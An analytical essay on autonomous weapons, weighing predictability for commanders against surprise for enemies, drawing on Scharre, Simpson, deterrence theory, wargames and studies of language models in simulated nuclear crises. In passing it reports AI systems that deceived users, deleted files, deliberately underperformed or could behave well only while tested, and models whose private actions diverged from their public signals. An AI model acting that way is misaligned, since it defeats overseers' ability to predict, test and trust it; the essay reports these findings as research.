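In a speech at the Quantico Marine base on 30 September 2026, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two weeks later, he said each service would also set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The plan had grown since April, when he told Congress to expect a lower-level "sub-unified" command.

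The command does not yet exist. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the timetable set in a memo of 30 November. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin limited operations by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, and the project's leaders are due to discuss the command's powers with legislators by the end of December. If Congress does not pass the legislation, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers, according to the memo.

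According to the memo, the command's officially approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems quickly, "operationalize adaptation" and win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The mission statement does not mention testing or predictability. Low cost makes some surprises tolerable, because an army can afford to lose a cheap drone that tries a strange manoeuvre and crashes, but it does not protect the people below if the drone is carrying a warhead.

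A single command could help commanders predict how their drones will behave if it collected flight records and failures from every service. An Army unit would then know before launch that the Navy's version of a drone had confused fishing boats with landing craft. But if every service's drones used the same recognition network, an enemy who found one good decoy could use it against all of them. The command would need to share lessons from failures without making every drone fail in the same way.

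### What commanders still have to decide

None of these texts resolves the conflict between foresight and surprise. The British definition assumed that this conflict would not affect results, and the January strategy favours speed without specifying how much foresight a commander may give up for it. Directive 3000.09 comes closest to a workable arrangement because it relies on testing for most of the foresight and lets commanders seek surprise through tactics.

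But a surprising tactic can take a machine outside the conditions in which anyone tested it. The directive tells combatant commanders to use autonomous weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing, training and doctrine. Suppose engineers have tested a drone only by day, against trucks on open roads. The enemy works this out and moves its trucks at night, along forest tracks. Sending the drone there would probably surprise the enemy, but nobody would know how often it mistakes a tractor for a truck in the dark, and the commander would be using it in a way that its tests do not support.

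Commanders can avoid this choice only if someone has prepared earlier. A test programme that included trials in forests and darkness, and kept the results secret, would give them tactics they understood and the enemy did not expect. Such a programme takes longer than testing only the expected use, and a department that ranks its projects by speed may be reluctant to pay for it.

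## What Paul Scharre and other analysts conclude

Directive 3000.09 requires commanders to foresee what their weapons will do, but it does not specify how much foresight they may give up to surprise an enemy. Paul Scharre led the Pentagon group that drafted the directive's 2012 version, and has since written about both predictability and surprise at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His early work is mostly about machines that surprise their owners. In 2023 he argued that fighting in ways no human would is a major potential advantage, and reconciling the two arguments takes some work.

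### Control as foresight and correction

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, divides operators' control over an autonomous system into the ability to predict what it will do in its surroundings, including when it will fail, and the ability to correct it when it does something they did not intend. A toaster that burns bread at random is only a nuisance, because its owner can unplug it. If an armed drone is out of radio contact, its operators cannot correct it and must rely on their prediction of what it will do.

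How much damage a failure does therefore depends on how long it runs before someone steps in. Scharre calls the worst case a weapon's damage potential. It rises with the danger of the task, the delay before correction, the speed of attack, the supply of ammunition and the weapon's reach. He gives no formula, but for a fleet of identical weapons most of his list fits into one:

damage potential = n × h × min(r × t, m)

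Here n is the number of weapons that share a flaw, h is the harm from one wrong attack, r is the number of attacks each weapon makes per hour, t is the hours until someone stops them, and m is the number of attacks each has ammunition for. Fifty drones that each carry four missiles and fire one an hour could make 50 wrong attacks if their owners stopped them after an hour, and 200 if nobody could stop them. Every copy of a program has the same flaws, whereas soldiers in the same situation tend to make different mistakes.

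Scharre compares four weapons that could all use the same sensor to find enemy radars. The two drones are imaginary.

| Weapon | Who chooses the particular radar | Time it can search | Wrong targets before a person can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | The operator, before launch | About 4½ minutes | One |
| Harpy, a loitering munition that dives on its target | The weapon | Over 2½ hours | One |
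| Drone that asks for approval | The operator, by radio | Hours | One |
| Fully autonomous drone | The drone | 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

The comparison also supports operating limits. Giving the last drone fewer missiles or a shorter flight would reduce the damage it could do, even if nobody could reach it by radio.

Scharre argues that complex machines may behave predictably and safely in most conditions, but that as a system grows more complex, its operators become less sure where those conditions end. One reason is software errors. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre writes that rigorous testing leaves 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code in the best cases, so the 24 million lines in an F-35 fighter would contain between 2,400 and 12,000. In 2007 the computers of eight F-22 fighters crashed as the aircraft crossed the International Date Line. Engineers knew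 that the line existed, but their tests had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

Small faults can also combine to cause failures that nobody foresaw, which the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents." They are hard to stop in a tightly coupled system, where one part affects the next immediately and people have no time to work out what is happening. Any particular accident may be very unlikely, but over enough years some accident is almost certain.

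### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot air and missile defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The crew had seconds to decide whether to fire at what appeared to be an enemy missile diving towards their radar.

Several safeguards had failed. The Patriot's computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado was not broadcasting the signal that identifies friendly aircraft, and the Patriot battery lacked the codes to read it anyway. The battery's equipment was too old to connect to other units' radars, so the 22-year-old lieutenant in charge asked over the radio whether anyone else could see the missile. Nobody could, but other radars might have been in the wrong place to see it. Tests had already shown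 that the Patriot could make this mistake. According to Scharre, the Army had neither corrected the problem nor included it in operators' training.

The Army then ordered crews to approve any shot at an anti-radiation missile by hand, and to keep their launchers on standby. Ballistic missiles leave less time to react, so batteries could still fire at those automatically. On 2 April one battery detected a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because its radar and another Patriot's were interfering with each other. The commander ordered the launchers from standby to ready. Scharre writes that the operator either did not know the system was set to fire automatically or had forgotten what that setting meant. Two missiles launched and hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Army's new precautions addressed the previous accident, but they gave crews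 the impression that nothing would fire without their approval, when batteries could still fire automatically at ballistic missiles.

Scharre concludes that people who supervise machines do not reliably prevent accidents, since a person approved the first shot and a person's order set off the second, but that they can stop one accident from becoming many. He bases the second conclusion on an imagined case, a fully autonomous Patriot that nobody could switch off. He grants that the F/A-18's bad luck would probably not have recurred, but thinks the Tornado error could have. A near miss supports his view. The day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar.

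The Patriot's failure rate depends on whether failures are divided by engagements or by chances to misidentify an aircraft. In 2016 Scharre counted two shootdowns in 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. In 2018 he added the F-16 incident to both numbers, which gives three in 12, or 25 per cent. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties among more than sixty batteries, so the Patriots had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. Two shootdowns in two million chances would be a failure rate of one in a million, which no realistic number of test flights would reveal.

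### A machine that only its owners can predict

The US Navy's Aegis, which links a warship's radar to its weapons, can also fire by itself, but its crews know much better what it will do than Patriot crews do. Months before a deployment, a ship's officers and senior sailors write the rules for what Aegis may engage and how much human approval it needs. When they arrive, they run those rules against real radar traffic, with a key turned so that no weapon can launch. Scharre concludes that the automation in Aegis carries out the captain's intentions, whereas the automation in the Patriot carried out its designers' intentions, which the operators might not fully understand.

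He presents this as a safety practice, but it can also make a ship harder for an enemy to predict. Two ships with the same software can carry different rules, so an enemy who has studied one cannot be sure how the other will respond. Writing and testing the rules helps the crew predict what their own ship will do, in a way that isn't open to the enemy.

More automation might have prevented the worst Aegis accident. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an airliner for a fighter during a gun battle with Iranian boats and shot it down, killing 290 people. The airliner was following a commercial route and identifying itself by radio signal, so Scharre thinks an automated system following well-written rules should not have fired on it. By 2018 the Navy had gone nearly thirty years without a similar disaster, though mostly in peacetime.

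Scharre doubts that fully autonomous weapons could match Aegis. Aegis crews learn from daily use in the place where they operate, usually with nobody trying to sabotage them, and they are present when something goes wrong. A fully autonomous weapon at war would have none of these advantages. To be safe, it would have to be "exceptionally predictable to the user but not to the enemy", and fall back on harmless behaviour when it failed. He knew of no precedent for such a machine. When he asked Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Navy's Aegis training centre, about leaving an Aegis ship to fight with nobody aboard, Galluch said he didn't have many good answers.

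Scharre wants military AI that its commanders can predict and its enemies cannot, two aims that are supposed to conflict. He explains that users want predictability, but that it can become a weakness once an enemy exploits it, which he called "behavioral hacking" in 2016. He does not explain how to build a machine with both properties. Secret keys, ship-specific rules and private testing each provide some of what he asks for, but only for behaviour that the owners have chosen or seen.

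Researchers had made images that looked like static or wavy lines to people, but that neural networks identified as a peacock or a cheetah with over 99 per cent confidence. Training a network to reject some of these images did not help, because the researchers could always make more. Scharre concluded in 2018 that using such networks for autonomous targeting would be "extremely irresponsible" until someone found a solution. Armed forces have since used them for this purpose without a solution, as the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 shows.

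### Fighting differently as an advantage

In *Army of None*, Scharre describes AlphaGo's strange move against Lee Sedol as a pleasant surprise. He contrasts it with a nonsensical move that a bug caused the chess computer Deep Blue to make in 1997, and warns that surprises that are harmless in a game can kill people in war. Five years later, in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, he treated AlphaGo's move as a sign of what armed forces stand to gain.

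Most of the advantages he lists there would work even against an enemy who expected them. Programs react faster, aim more precisely, watch a whole map at once and make few careless mistakes. After playing the program AlphaStar at the strategy game StarCraft II, the professional Grzegorz Komincz said he had realised how much he relied on forcing opponents into errors. He could not rely on that against a program that seldom makes them, even if he were warned beforehand. But an enemy who foresaw a new strategy could prepare for it.

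Scharre thinks armed forces will find it easier to trust a program whose advantage they can identify, such as quick reflexes, and that faith in a program with opaque reasoning and an unknown long-term plan "may be a harder sell". This is a plausible forecast of what officers will accept, but the Patriot suggests it is a poor guide to what they should accept. Everyone understood why the Patriot was useful against ballistic missiles, but this did not help the crew foresee that it was about to fire at nothing. Fast systems also leave the least time for correction, so they can do more damage. A strange campaign plan is harder to trust, but it may take days to carry out, and a staff that sees it going wrong can often stop it.

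The 2023 article recommends spending more on experiments, prototypes and war games, so that soldiers learn what these programs do well and badly. Many of the programs' surprising behaviors should then become familiar to their owners but not to the enemy. This approach is limited because, as Scharre explained in 2018, testers cannot test a situation they have not imagined.

A program that works with people may also lose some of its strangeness. Scharre notes that in Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and alliances, programs have to train on human data to cooperate with human players. A drone trained this way would be easier for friendly pilots to anticipate, and probably for enemy pilots too, because they have learned from much the same human practice.

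### Rules for machines that people cannot supervise

In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (CNAS, March 2026), Scharre expects swarms to overwhelm human defenders, who will respond by using more autonomy themselves. As people hand over more tasks, they will no longer be able to supervise everything the software does and "will be forced to trust the AI system".

Scharre gives reasons not to trust AI blindly. Language models invent things and may give analysts whatever confirms their existing beliefs about the enemy. Enemies can corrupt training data or leave false information for a system to find. In tests, some AI systems have deceived users, deleted files and deliberately performed badly. Scharre compares such scheming to an insider threat, a danger from someone an organisation already trusts. A scheming system could behave well throughout a test programme, which is a problem for any commander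 who relies on tests to predict what it will do.

Scharre calls the loss of trust after the Patriot shootdowns even more catastrophic than the shootdowns, because the US military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion. "Catastrophic" is a strong word, since the invasion succeeded. Still, the case shows that when a weapon surprises its owners, they can lose more than they lost in the accident, because they may stop using the weapon and so be unable to surprise the enemy with it.

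Two cyberweapons in the commentary show how fixed limits can prevent harm when a weapon spreads beyond its targets. Stuxnet, built to damage Iranian centrifuges, spread to computers in 150 countries, but its safeguards kept it from doing harm there. The Russian worm NotPetya, which had no such safeguards, spread beyond its Ukrainian targets in 2017 and caused $10 billion in damage.

Scharre makes a practical case for rules, writing that armed forces need them because they want their weapons to work as intended. He does not consider autonomy inherently illegal or unethical. He also supports the Pentagon's emphasis on speed. In his view, bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military culture, rather than policy or ethical worries, hold back the adoption of AI. He adds that methods for assuring that AI works "will need to catch up".

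Scharre's early and late arguments are consistent. He saw as early as 2016 that more sophisticated systems cope with more situations, and he still warned in 2023 that programs are brittle. His forecast of how much people can supervise did change. In 2016 he recommended teams in which software does the precise work and a person approves each target, and he thought this would take little extra time for many uses. He modelled the teams on "centaur" chess, in which a human and a computer play as partners. But he conceded in a footnote that the human adds nothing when moves must come within a minute, and that this time limit would probably grow until the human added nothing at any speed.

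Scharre divides control of a machine into two parts, predicting what it will do and correcting it. If people can no longer correct it in time, they have only prediction left, and prediction is hardest for machines valued because they fight in ways nobody expects. Experiments and war games can restore some of the ability to predict them. Where behavior remains unpredictable, a commander would need limits that hold without supervision, as Stuxnet's did. The 2026 commentary does not develop that idea into a general rule.

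### The argument from unpredictable brilliance

Scharre expected armed forces to find opaque strategies hard to accept. The philosopher Thomas Simpson discusses such strategies in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, a book chapter about software that recommends plans to a commander. The chapter's latest sources date from 2023. Simpson calls a move "unpredictable brilliance" if it proves decisive but human experts would not have chosen it, perhaps even if a program had advised it. His argument runs roughly as follows.

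1. Decision aids will sometimes recommend plans outside the range that human commanders would consider.
2. The greatest advantage from such software probably lies in those plans, because they can exploit an enemy's errors and throw its forces off balance.
3. To an experienced officer, the same plans will look wasteful or dangerous.
4. The officer therefore has to trust either the program or her own judgement, and cannot tell from the plan itself which is right.

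A commander who trusts her own judgment over the program's can defend her decision by accepted military standards, but she gives up the advantage the program offers. If she follows the program instead, she may send soldiers to their deaths for a reason that nobody can explain to them.

In Simpson's example, a program sends a tank into a town, where standard practice is to send soldiers on foot because enemy infantry can easily ambush tanks between buildings. The program may have calculated that the streets are almost certainly empty, and that only a tank can reach and dislodge the troops digging in around a bridge on the far side. The commander sees the order but not the calculation. If she follows it, she risks failing in her mission and shifts danger from some of her soldiers to others. Nobody can know beforehand whether the strange plan is safer than an ordinary one, or be sure afterwards,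 since the ordinary plan was never tried.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which games support only partly. AlphaGo's move impressed experts because no human would have played it, but a later version, AlphaGo Zero, beat the original program 100–0. Both players were programs, so human astonishment cannot explain that result, and the later version won because it played better. Falco, too, owed much of its success in the simulated dogfights to precision. If most of the advantage in war comes from doing familiar things better, commanders can have most of it without accepting plans they do not understand. Simpson could reply that if two armies had equally good software, only the strange plans could give either one an advantage.

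One objection to the fourth premise is that the commander will have trained with the program and will know its record. Simpson agrees that this helps, but answers that exercises do not pit her against the real enemy, who will keep adapting. He is right, and the record may also include too few surprising plans to show how well they work. Suppose a staff tests 200 recommendations in war games. Officers might have proposed 180 of these themselves, and 171 of those work. The other 20 surprise them, and 10 of those work. The program's overall success rate is 90.5 per cent, but its rate for surprising plans is 50 per cent, and with only 20 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 per cent. A commander whose own plan has a 60 per cent chance of success can't tell from this record whether to accept a surprising one.

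But Simpson goes too far in holding that the commander has only the program's general reliability to guide her. A plan depends on facts about the world, and people can check some of them without following the program's reasoning. In the tank example, the commander could ask what would have to be true for the order to make sense, then send a small drone to look for infantry in the streets. Checking takes time and may alert the enemy, but it would let her decide using reconnaissance instead of choosing between two kinds of trust.

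### Who answers for a plan nobody understood

Simpson thinks these programs will also move responsibility away from commanders. He imagines a ship's gun that has to hit 1,000 incoming drones in five seconds while an operator holds down a button to approve the shots. She is formally in control, but it would be unfair to blame her for one bad shot among the thousand. He argues that a commander who follows a program's strange advice is in a similar position if she uses the program as instructed. Most of the responsibility then belongs to the people and institutions that approved the program and regulate its use. The commander would also lose the credit for victories won with it, and Simpson foresees a "post-heroic era" for senior command.

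The comparison is weaker than it looks because the gun's operator has five seconds, while a commander with a written plan may have an afternoon to question it. Simpson also leaves the commander to confirm that the program suits the situation, which is a large part of her work in a war where the enemy keeps changing its methods.

Some medical ethicists object to similar software for doctors because patients may want to understand and share in decisions about their treatment, even if this leads to worse results. Simpson replies that patients may accept worse odds for themselves, but soldiers under orders do not choose their risks, so commanders must not give up their soldiers' safety for an explanation. In his view, a commander has a duty to follow a program's plan if the military knows it would achieve the objective better and at less risk. But his own account of war implies that armed forces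 will seldom know this about the most surprising plans.

Requiring commanders to follow the program would also help an enemy who had stolen it, because the enemy could run it to predict their next order. Commanders who sometimes refused would be harder to predict.

### Doubts that success in games carries over to war

Simpson and Scharre both draw on games, but Jon Lindsay, a scholar of military technology, doubts that war resembles the settings in which AI has done well. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, he points out that commercial AI depends on plentiful data, repeated chances to learn and stable institutions such as the rule of law. War is rare, confused and lawless by comparison, so AI's commercial success may be a poor guide to how it will perform in war.

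Lindsay's strongest premise is that war provides too little experience for AI to learn from. Self-play can partly make up for this shortage. AlphaGo Zero learned from 4.9 million games against itself and none between humans, but only because a computer can reproduce the rules of Go exactly. Engineers can also simulate the physics of a turning jet fairly well, and flying skills learned in simulators carried over to the X-62A. They have no comparable model of how a government will respond to the loss of a city. The war in Ukraine has given makers of small drones more combat data, though tactics there change so fast that the data soon go out of date. His argument is therefore much stronger against programs that plan campaigns than against programs that fly or aim.

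Lindsay also criticises the habit of imagining new weapons in old wars. He grants that a drone swarm might quickly destroy today's infantry company, but argues that the company would change too, just as armies stopped fighting with spears when their enemies had machine guns. This is a good reason to expect any one surprise to wear off, though an army can still win battles before its enemy adapts. His joke that war at machine speed is "just 10 years away, and it always will be" is less convincing now that both sides in Ukraine use AI-powered drones and AI software has flown a real jet in mock dogfights.

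Johnson (2022) raises a more philosophical objection in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*. The OODA loop is the American strategist John Boyd's model of decision-making, in which people observe, orient themselves, decide and act. Johnson argues that Boyd cared most about orientation, or how culture, experience and new information shape what an observation means. Popular versions of the model instead treat it as a race that the faster side wins, which would favour machines. Johnson doubts that machines can orient themselves reliably in war, where small causes can have huge effects and, as Clausewitz wrote, force acts on a living enemy who reacts. He concludes that AI cannot effectively or reliably complement human strategic judgement, let alone replace it, and that its spread will make human commanders more important.

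The argument that war is too unpredictable for AI would also rule out generals. A decision aid is useful to a commander if it improves on what her staff would have done without it, even if it cannot foresee the course of a war. Relying on flat statements from 2022 about what AI cannot do is also risky, because the programs have improved so much since then.

Johnson could better reply that people can notice when a problem has changed. *Army of None* gives an example from 2011, when IBM's Watson competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. A human contestant answered "the 20s" and the host ruled it wrong. Watson then gave the same answer, because its designers had not thought it worthwhile to have it process the other players' answers. Today's programs would be unlikely to make that mistake, but a commander still has to ask what relevant information a program cannot receive, and an enemy will be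 looking for the same gaps.

Scharre agrees with the sceptics that the particular methods and tactics that win computer games would not work in real combat, but he expects more general qualities to carry over, such as speed, precision, coordination and calculated risk-taking. The evidence so far supports him on precision in flight. It is more doubtful that calculated risk-taking will carry over. OpenAI Five attacked boldly with badly wounded characters because it could judge very precisely when the risk was worth taking, and the game gave it the characters' exact remaining health. A drone commander can only roughly estimate how much ammunition the enemy has left, and the enemy will try to make that estimate wrong.

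## When an enemy's uncertainty is dangerous

Most arguments for surprise assume that a fight is already under way. But armed forces also try to prevent, limit and end fights, and for those purposes an enemy who cannot guess what comes next may be more dangerous than one who can. In a statement quoted by Harvard's Belfer Center, the Pentagon called for autonomous systems "harder to plan for, harder to hit, and harder to beat", and said it wanted China's leaders to think about the risks every day. Surprise and deterrence are compatible, but they need different kinds of predictability. China's leaders should be able to foresee that a war would go badly for them without their planners being able to work out how a swarm will approach their fleet.

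A navy can safely keep its convoy's route secret, but it can lose a great deal if the enemy misjudges how the navy will respond to an attack, a concession or a ceasefire, because the enemy bases its own choice on the response it expects.

### Why deterrence needs a foreseeable response

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making it expect that acting will cost too much. Suppose a government could seize an island worth 10 to it, and a war would cost it 100. Let q₁ be the chance of war it expects if it attacks, and q₀ the chance it expects if it holds back. Attacking is then worth 10 − 100q₁ and holding back is worth −100q₀, so the government holds back only if

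100 × (q₁ − q₀) > 10

A threat deters a government by making war more likely if it attacks than if it doesn't. A government that expects a 60 per cent chance of war if it attacks and 10 per cent if it doesn't will hold back. If it expects 60 and 55 per cent, it has more to fear but will attack, because holding back makes it hardly any safer. Machines that seem liable to strike whatever the enemy does are therefore poor deterrents, however frightening they are.

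Much the same is true of ending a war. A general considering withdrawal has to believe that the other side's drones won't attack the troops as they leave. If nobody can predict what the drones will do, staying in the trenches may look safer.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

The best-known argument on the other side comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he considered threats that would ruin the country that carried them out. Few opponents will believe that a government would deliberately start a ruinous war over an island, but they may well believe it would risk one, for example by sending its ships so close to theirs that an incident might get out of hand. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. It works because neither side can be sure of stopping the war once the risk has been created.

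In the island example, suppose the defender would lose 20 by giving up the island and 100 by going to war. It would not choose certain war, but it might accept a 15 per cent risk of war, an average loss of 15, if the attacker then gives way. The risk must be at least 10 per cent to deter the attacker. Above 20 per cent, the defender would lose more on average than by giving up the island.

So the threat requires considerable control. The defender leaves it to chance whether war breaks out, but has to set the size of the risk, make the enemy see it roughly as it is, and remove it once the enemy backs down. A commander who uses a mixed strategy can set the risk because the odds are written down, but the owner of a learned weapon with rare, undiscovered failures can't. If the true risk is 40 per cent, the defender is taking a gamble it would have refused. If the enemy thinks the risk is 2 per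 cent, the defender bears the full danger without deterring anyone. And if the machines remain just as dangerous after the enemy retreats, q₀ has risen along with q₁ and the enemy gains little by retreating.

Automation might still strengthen a threat by making it hard to withdraw. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Schwartz and Horowitz, which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because the systems reduce human control. The automation can only add credibility if the enemy knows about it and what sets it off. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre doubt that anyone would believe a government that claimed its machines would start a war and that no leader could stop them. They grant that automatic retaliation makes some sense for a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike,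 because it might reduce the pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning.

### A wargame with machines on both sides

RAND, an American research institute, tested some of these ideas in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future where China dominated East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance it, and all four had autonomous weapons. The lead researcher, Yuna Wong, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would make a conflict escalate at that speed too.

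The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, recounts the game move by move. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from a central AI adviser, but this had little effect. Japan and the United States then held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, but China only watched. Next, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed.

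China turned to unrestricted submarine operations, in which an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank. It also shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. Wong recalls that "it was a different game after that". China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which took casualties and withdrew, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

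The one-ship blockade surprised the Americans completely but gained China nothing, because a blockade is meant to pressure an opponent and the Americans did not understand this one. The missile-defence setting was a weak signal for a similar reason. RAND reports that players changed their machines' level of autonomy to show resolve, but a rival cannot see a software setting from outside. Attacks on uncrewed craft may also have seemed less dangerous than they were, since nobody died until the other side retaliated.

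According to the Sasakawa account, RAND thought escalation was least likely when people make the decisions and machines face the danger, as was mostly true of Japan and the United States. It thought escalation was most likely when machines make the decisions and people face the danger, as was mostly true of China. But the more cautious arrangement put the allies at a military disadvantage, because they were reacting while China chose when to escalate.

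One game can show that a chain of events is possible, but not how likely it is. Other players might have ignored the destroyer or let the submarine go. The game also cannot show that autonomy caused the escalation, since the same players might have escalated as much with crewed ships. RAND called the work exploratory and recommended more games.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a game from early 2023 in which 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security played out a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups, which faced the same scripted attacks from a rival. One group received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the other knew only that the rival had AI, not how the rival used it.

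Uncertainty about the rival's AI did not significantly change how players rated the risk of nuclear war, or their mix of diplomatic, economic and military measures. In the opening round, however, medium-strength moves that tested the rival made up 60 per cent of the uninformed group's choices and 36 per cent of the informed group's. After the rival launched large conventional strikes, the uninformed group hit back significantly harder, arguing that a strong blow would make up for what they didn't know. Twenty-nine players are too few for a firm conclusion, and the scripted rival would have escalated whatever they did, but this is the most direct evidence here that a country can provoke heavier attacks on itself by hiding how its military AI works.

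### Language models in simulated crises

In newer studies, language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, play the leaders. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, totaling 329 turns, as the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the rival's move and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

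| Model | Actions that matched its signals | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72–75% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72–75% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 did badly because it signalled restraint and then showed it, so its rivals learned that they could escalate safely. With a deadline, it sometimes escalated abruptly near the end, when its rivals still expected it to hold back. Claude mostly did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but it usually went further than it had signalled once it moved to nuclear levels. Gemini was the hardest to predict and won the fewest games. This is only weak evidence against erratic behaviour as a strategy, because the models differ in many other ways. Payne also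 told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable, which may explain some of their talk about using unpredictability as a tool.

Threats rarely worked. After 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats as well as attacks, the opponent de-escalated 25 per cent of the time. But no model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when it was losing, so the results are weak evidence on whether clear threats win more concessions than vague ones.

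The simulation also included accidents, in which it occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and only the side responsible was told that this was unintended. About 86 per cent of games had at least one accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. After one of its own accidents, Claude reasoned that the rival might think it was planned, which could give cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. Schelling's threat depends on the enemy understanding the danger, but in these games neither side could tell whether the other's action was an accident or a decision.

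It is unclear whether the escalation came more from the models or from the game. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that the models' training texts contributed to it, because the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. They add that games between models provide evidence about models but little about human leaders.

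In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that AI models escalate because of the objectives they are given. They simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers in three versions, with a few runs of each, and let the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. When the models set their own goals, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson acknowledge that so few runs can't be conclusive. But if they are right, a commander could make a machine much more dangerous in a crisis by changing one sentence of its orders.

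The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a model gives the same advice twice. It put 151 scenarios, in 9,514 versions, to eight American and Chinese models, asking each question five times and collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but the share of answers that recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

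Some of this inconsistency comes from the test. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options each time and used a setting that lets answers vary, and an army could avoid both. Removing the effect of the question itself would be harder. Across all models, the share of nuclear answers was 31 per cent when North Korea was asking for advice and 10 per cent when the United States was. Some of that difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

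Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation questions, giving the same answer all five times on 72 per cent of them, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. A different version of Gemini had been the erratic player in Payne's games, so results from one test may not hold for another model or task.

Concern about escalation goes back to 2024, when Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tested escalated in games between invented nations, often suddenly and in no reliable pattern. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and found considerable agreement but also significant differences. Those models are long out of date, but the newer studies have not removed the concern.

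### When two machines respond to each other

An army can test its own autonomous weapons thoroughly and still not know how they will react to an enemy's. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes two swarms close together in a political crisis, each ready to react to an attack within a fraction of a second. One swarm might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and evade or fire, and the other would then react to that. Neither army could have tested this encounter beforehand, because neither has the other's software.

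A small calculation shows why private testing isn't enough. Suppose swarm A sends up 1.3 drones for every enemy drone it sees, and swarm B sends up 0.9. Each exchange multiplies B's numbers by

1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17

If B starts with 10 drones, it has about 230 after 20 exchanges, which might take less than a minute. Whether the numbers grow depends on the product of the two sides' rules, and each side knows only its own. If A's engineers had tested their swarm against an imagined rival that sent up only 0.7 drones for each one it saw, the product would have been 0.91 and the confrontation would have faded away in the test.

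Something similar has happened in commerce. Altmann and Sauer recount how two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other on Amazon in 2011 until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. One seller eventually noticed, before anyone had bought the book. High-speed trading programs played an essential part in the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, during which automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. No authority can impose such a pause on two hostile armies, as a stock exchange can on everyone trading there.

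During the Cold War, American and Soviet warning systems gave several false alarms of nuclear attack, one of them caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds. People checked the warnings and held back from retaliating. They had at least ten minutes or so to do this, even when the warning was of missiles. Altmann and Sauer fear that armies will give up this time for human checks because it slows their weapons down.

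Horowitz and Scharre's CNAS paper also describes a danger that can arise without a malfunction. An autonomous vehicle on a tense border may carry out a response that its programmers chose beforehand and its commanders no longer want. If it fires, the other side has to guess whether a political leader intended it to.

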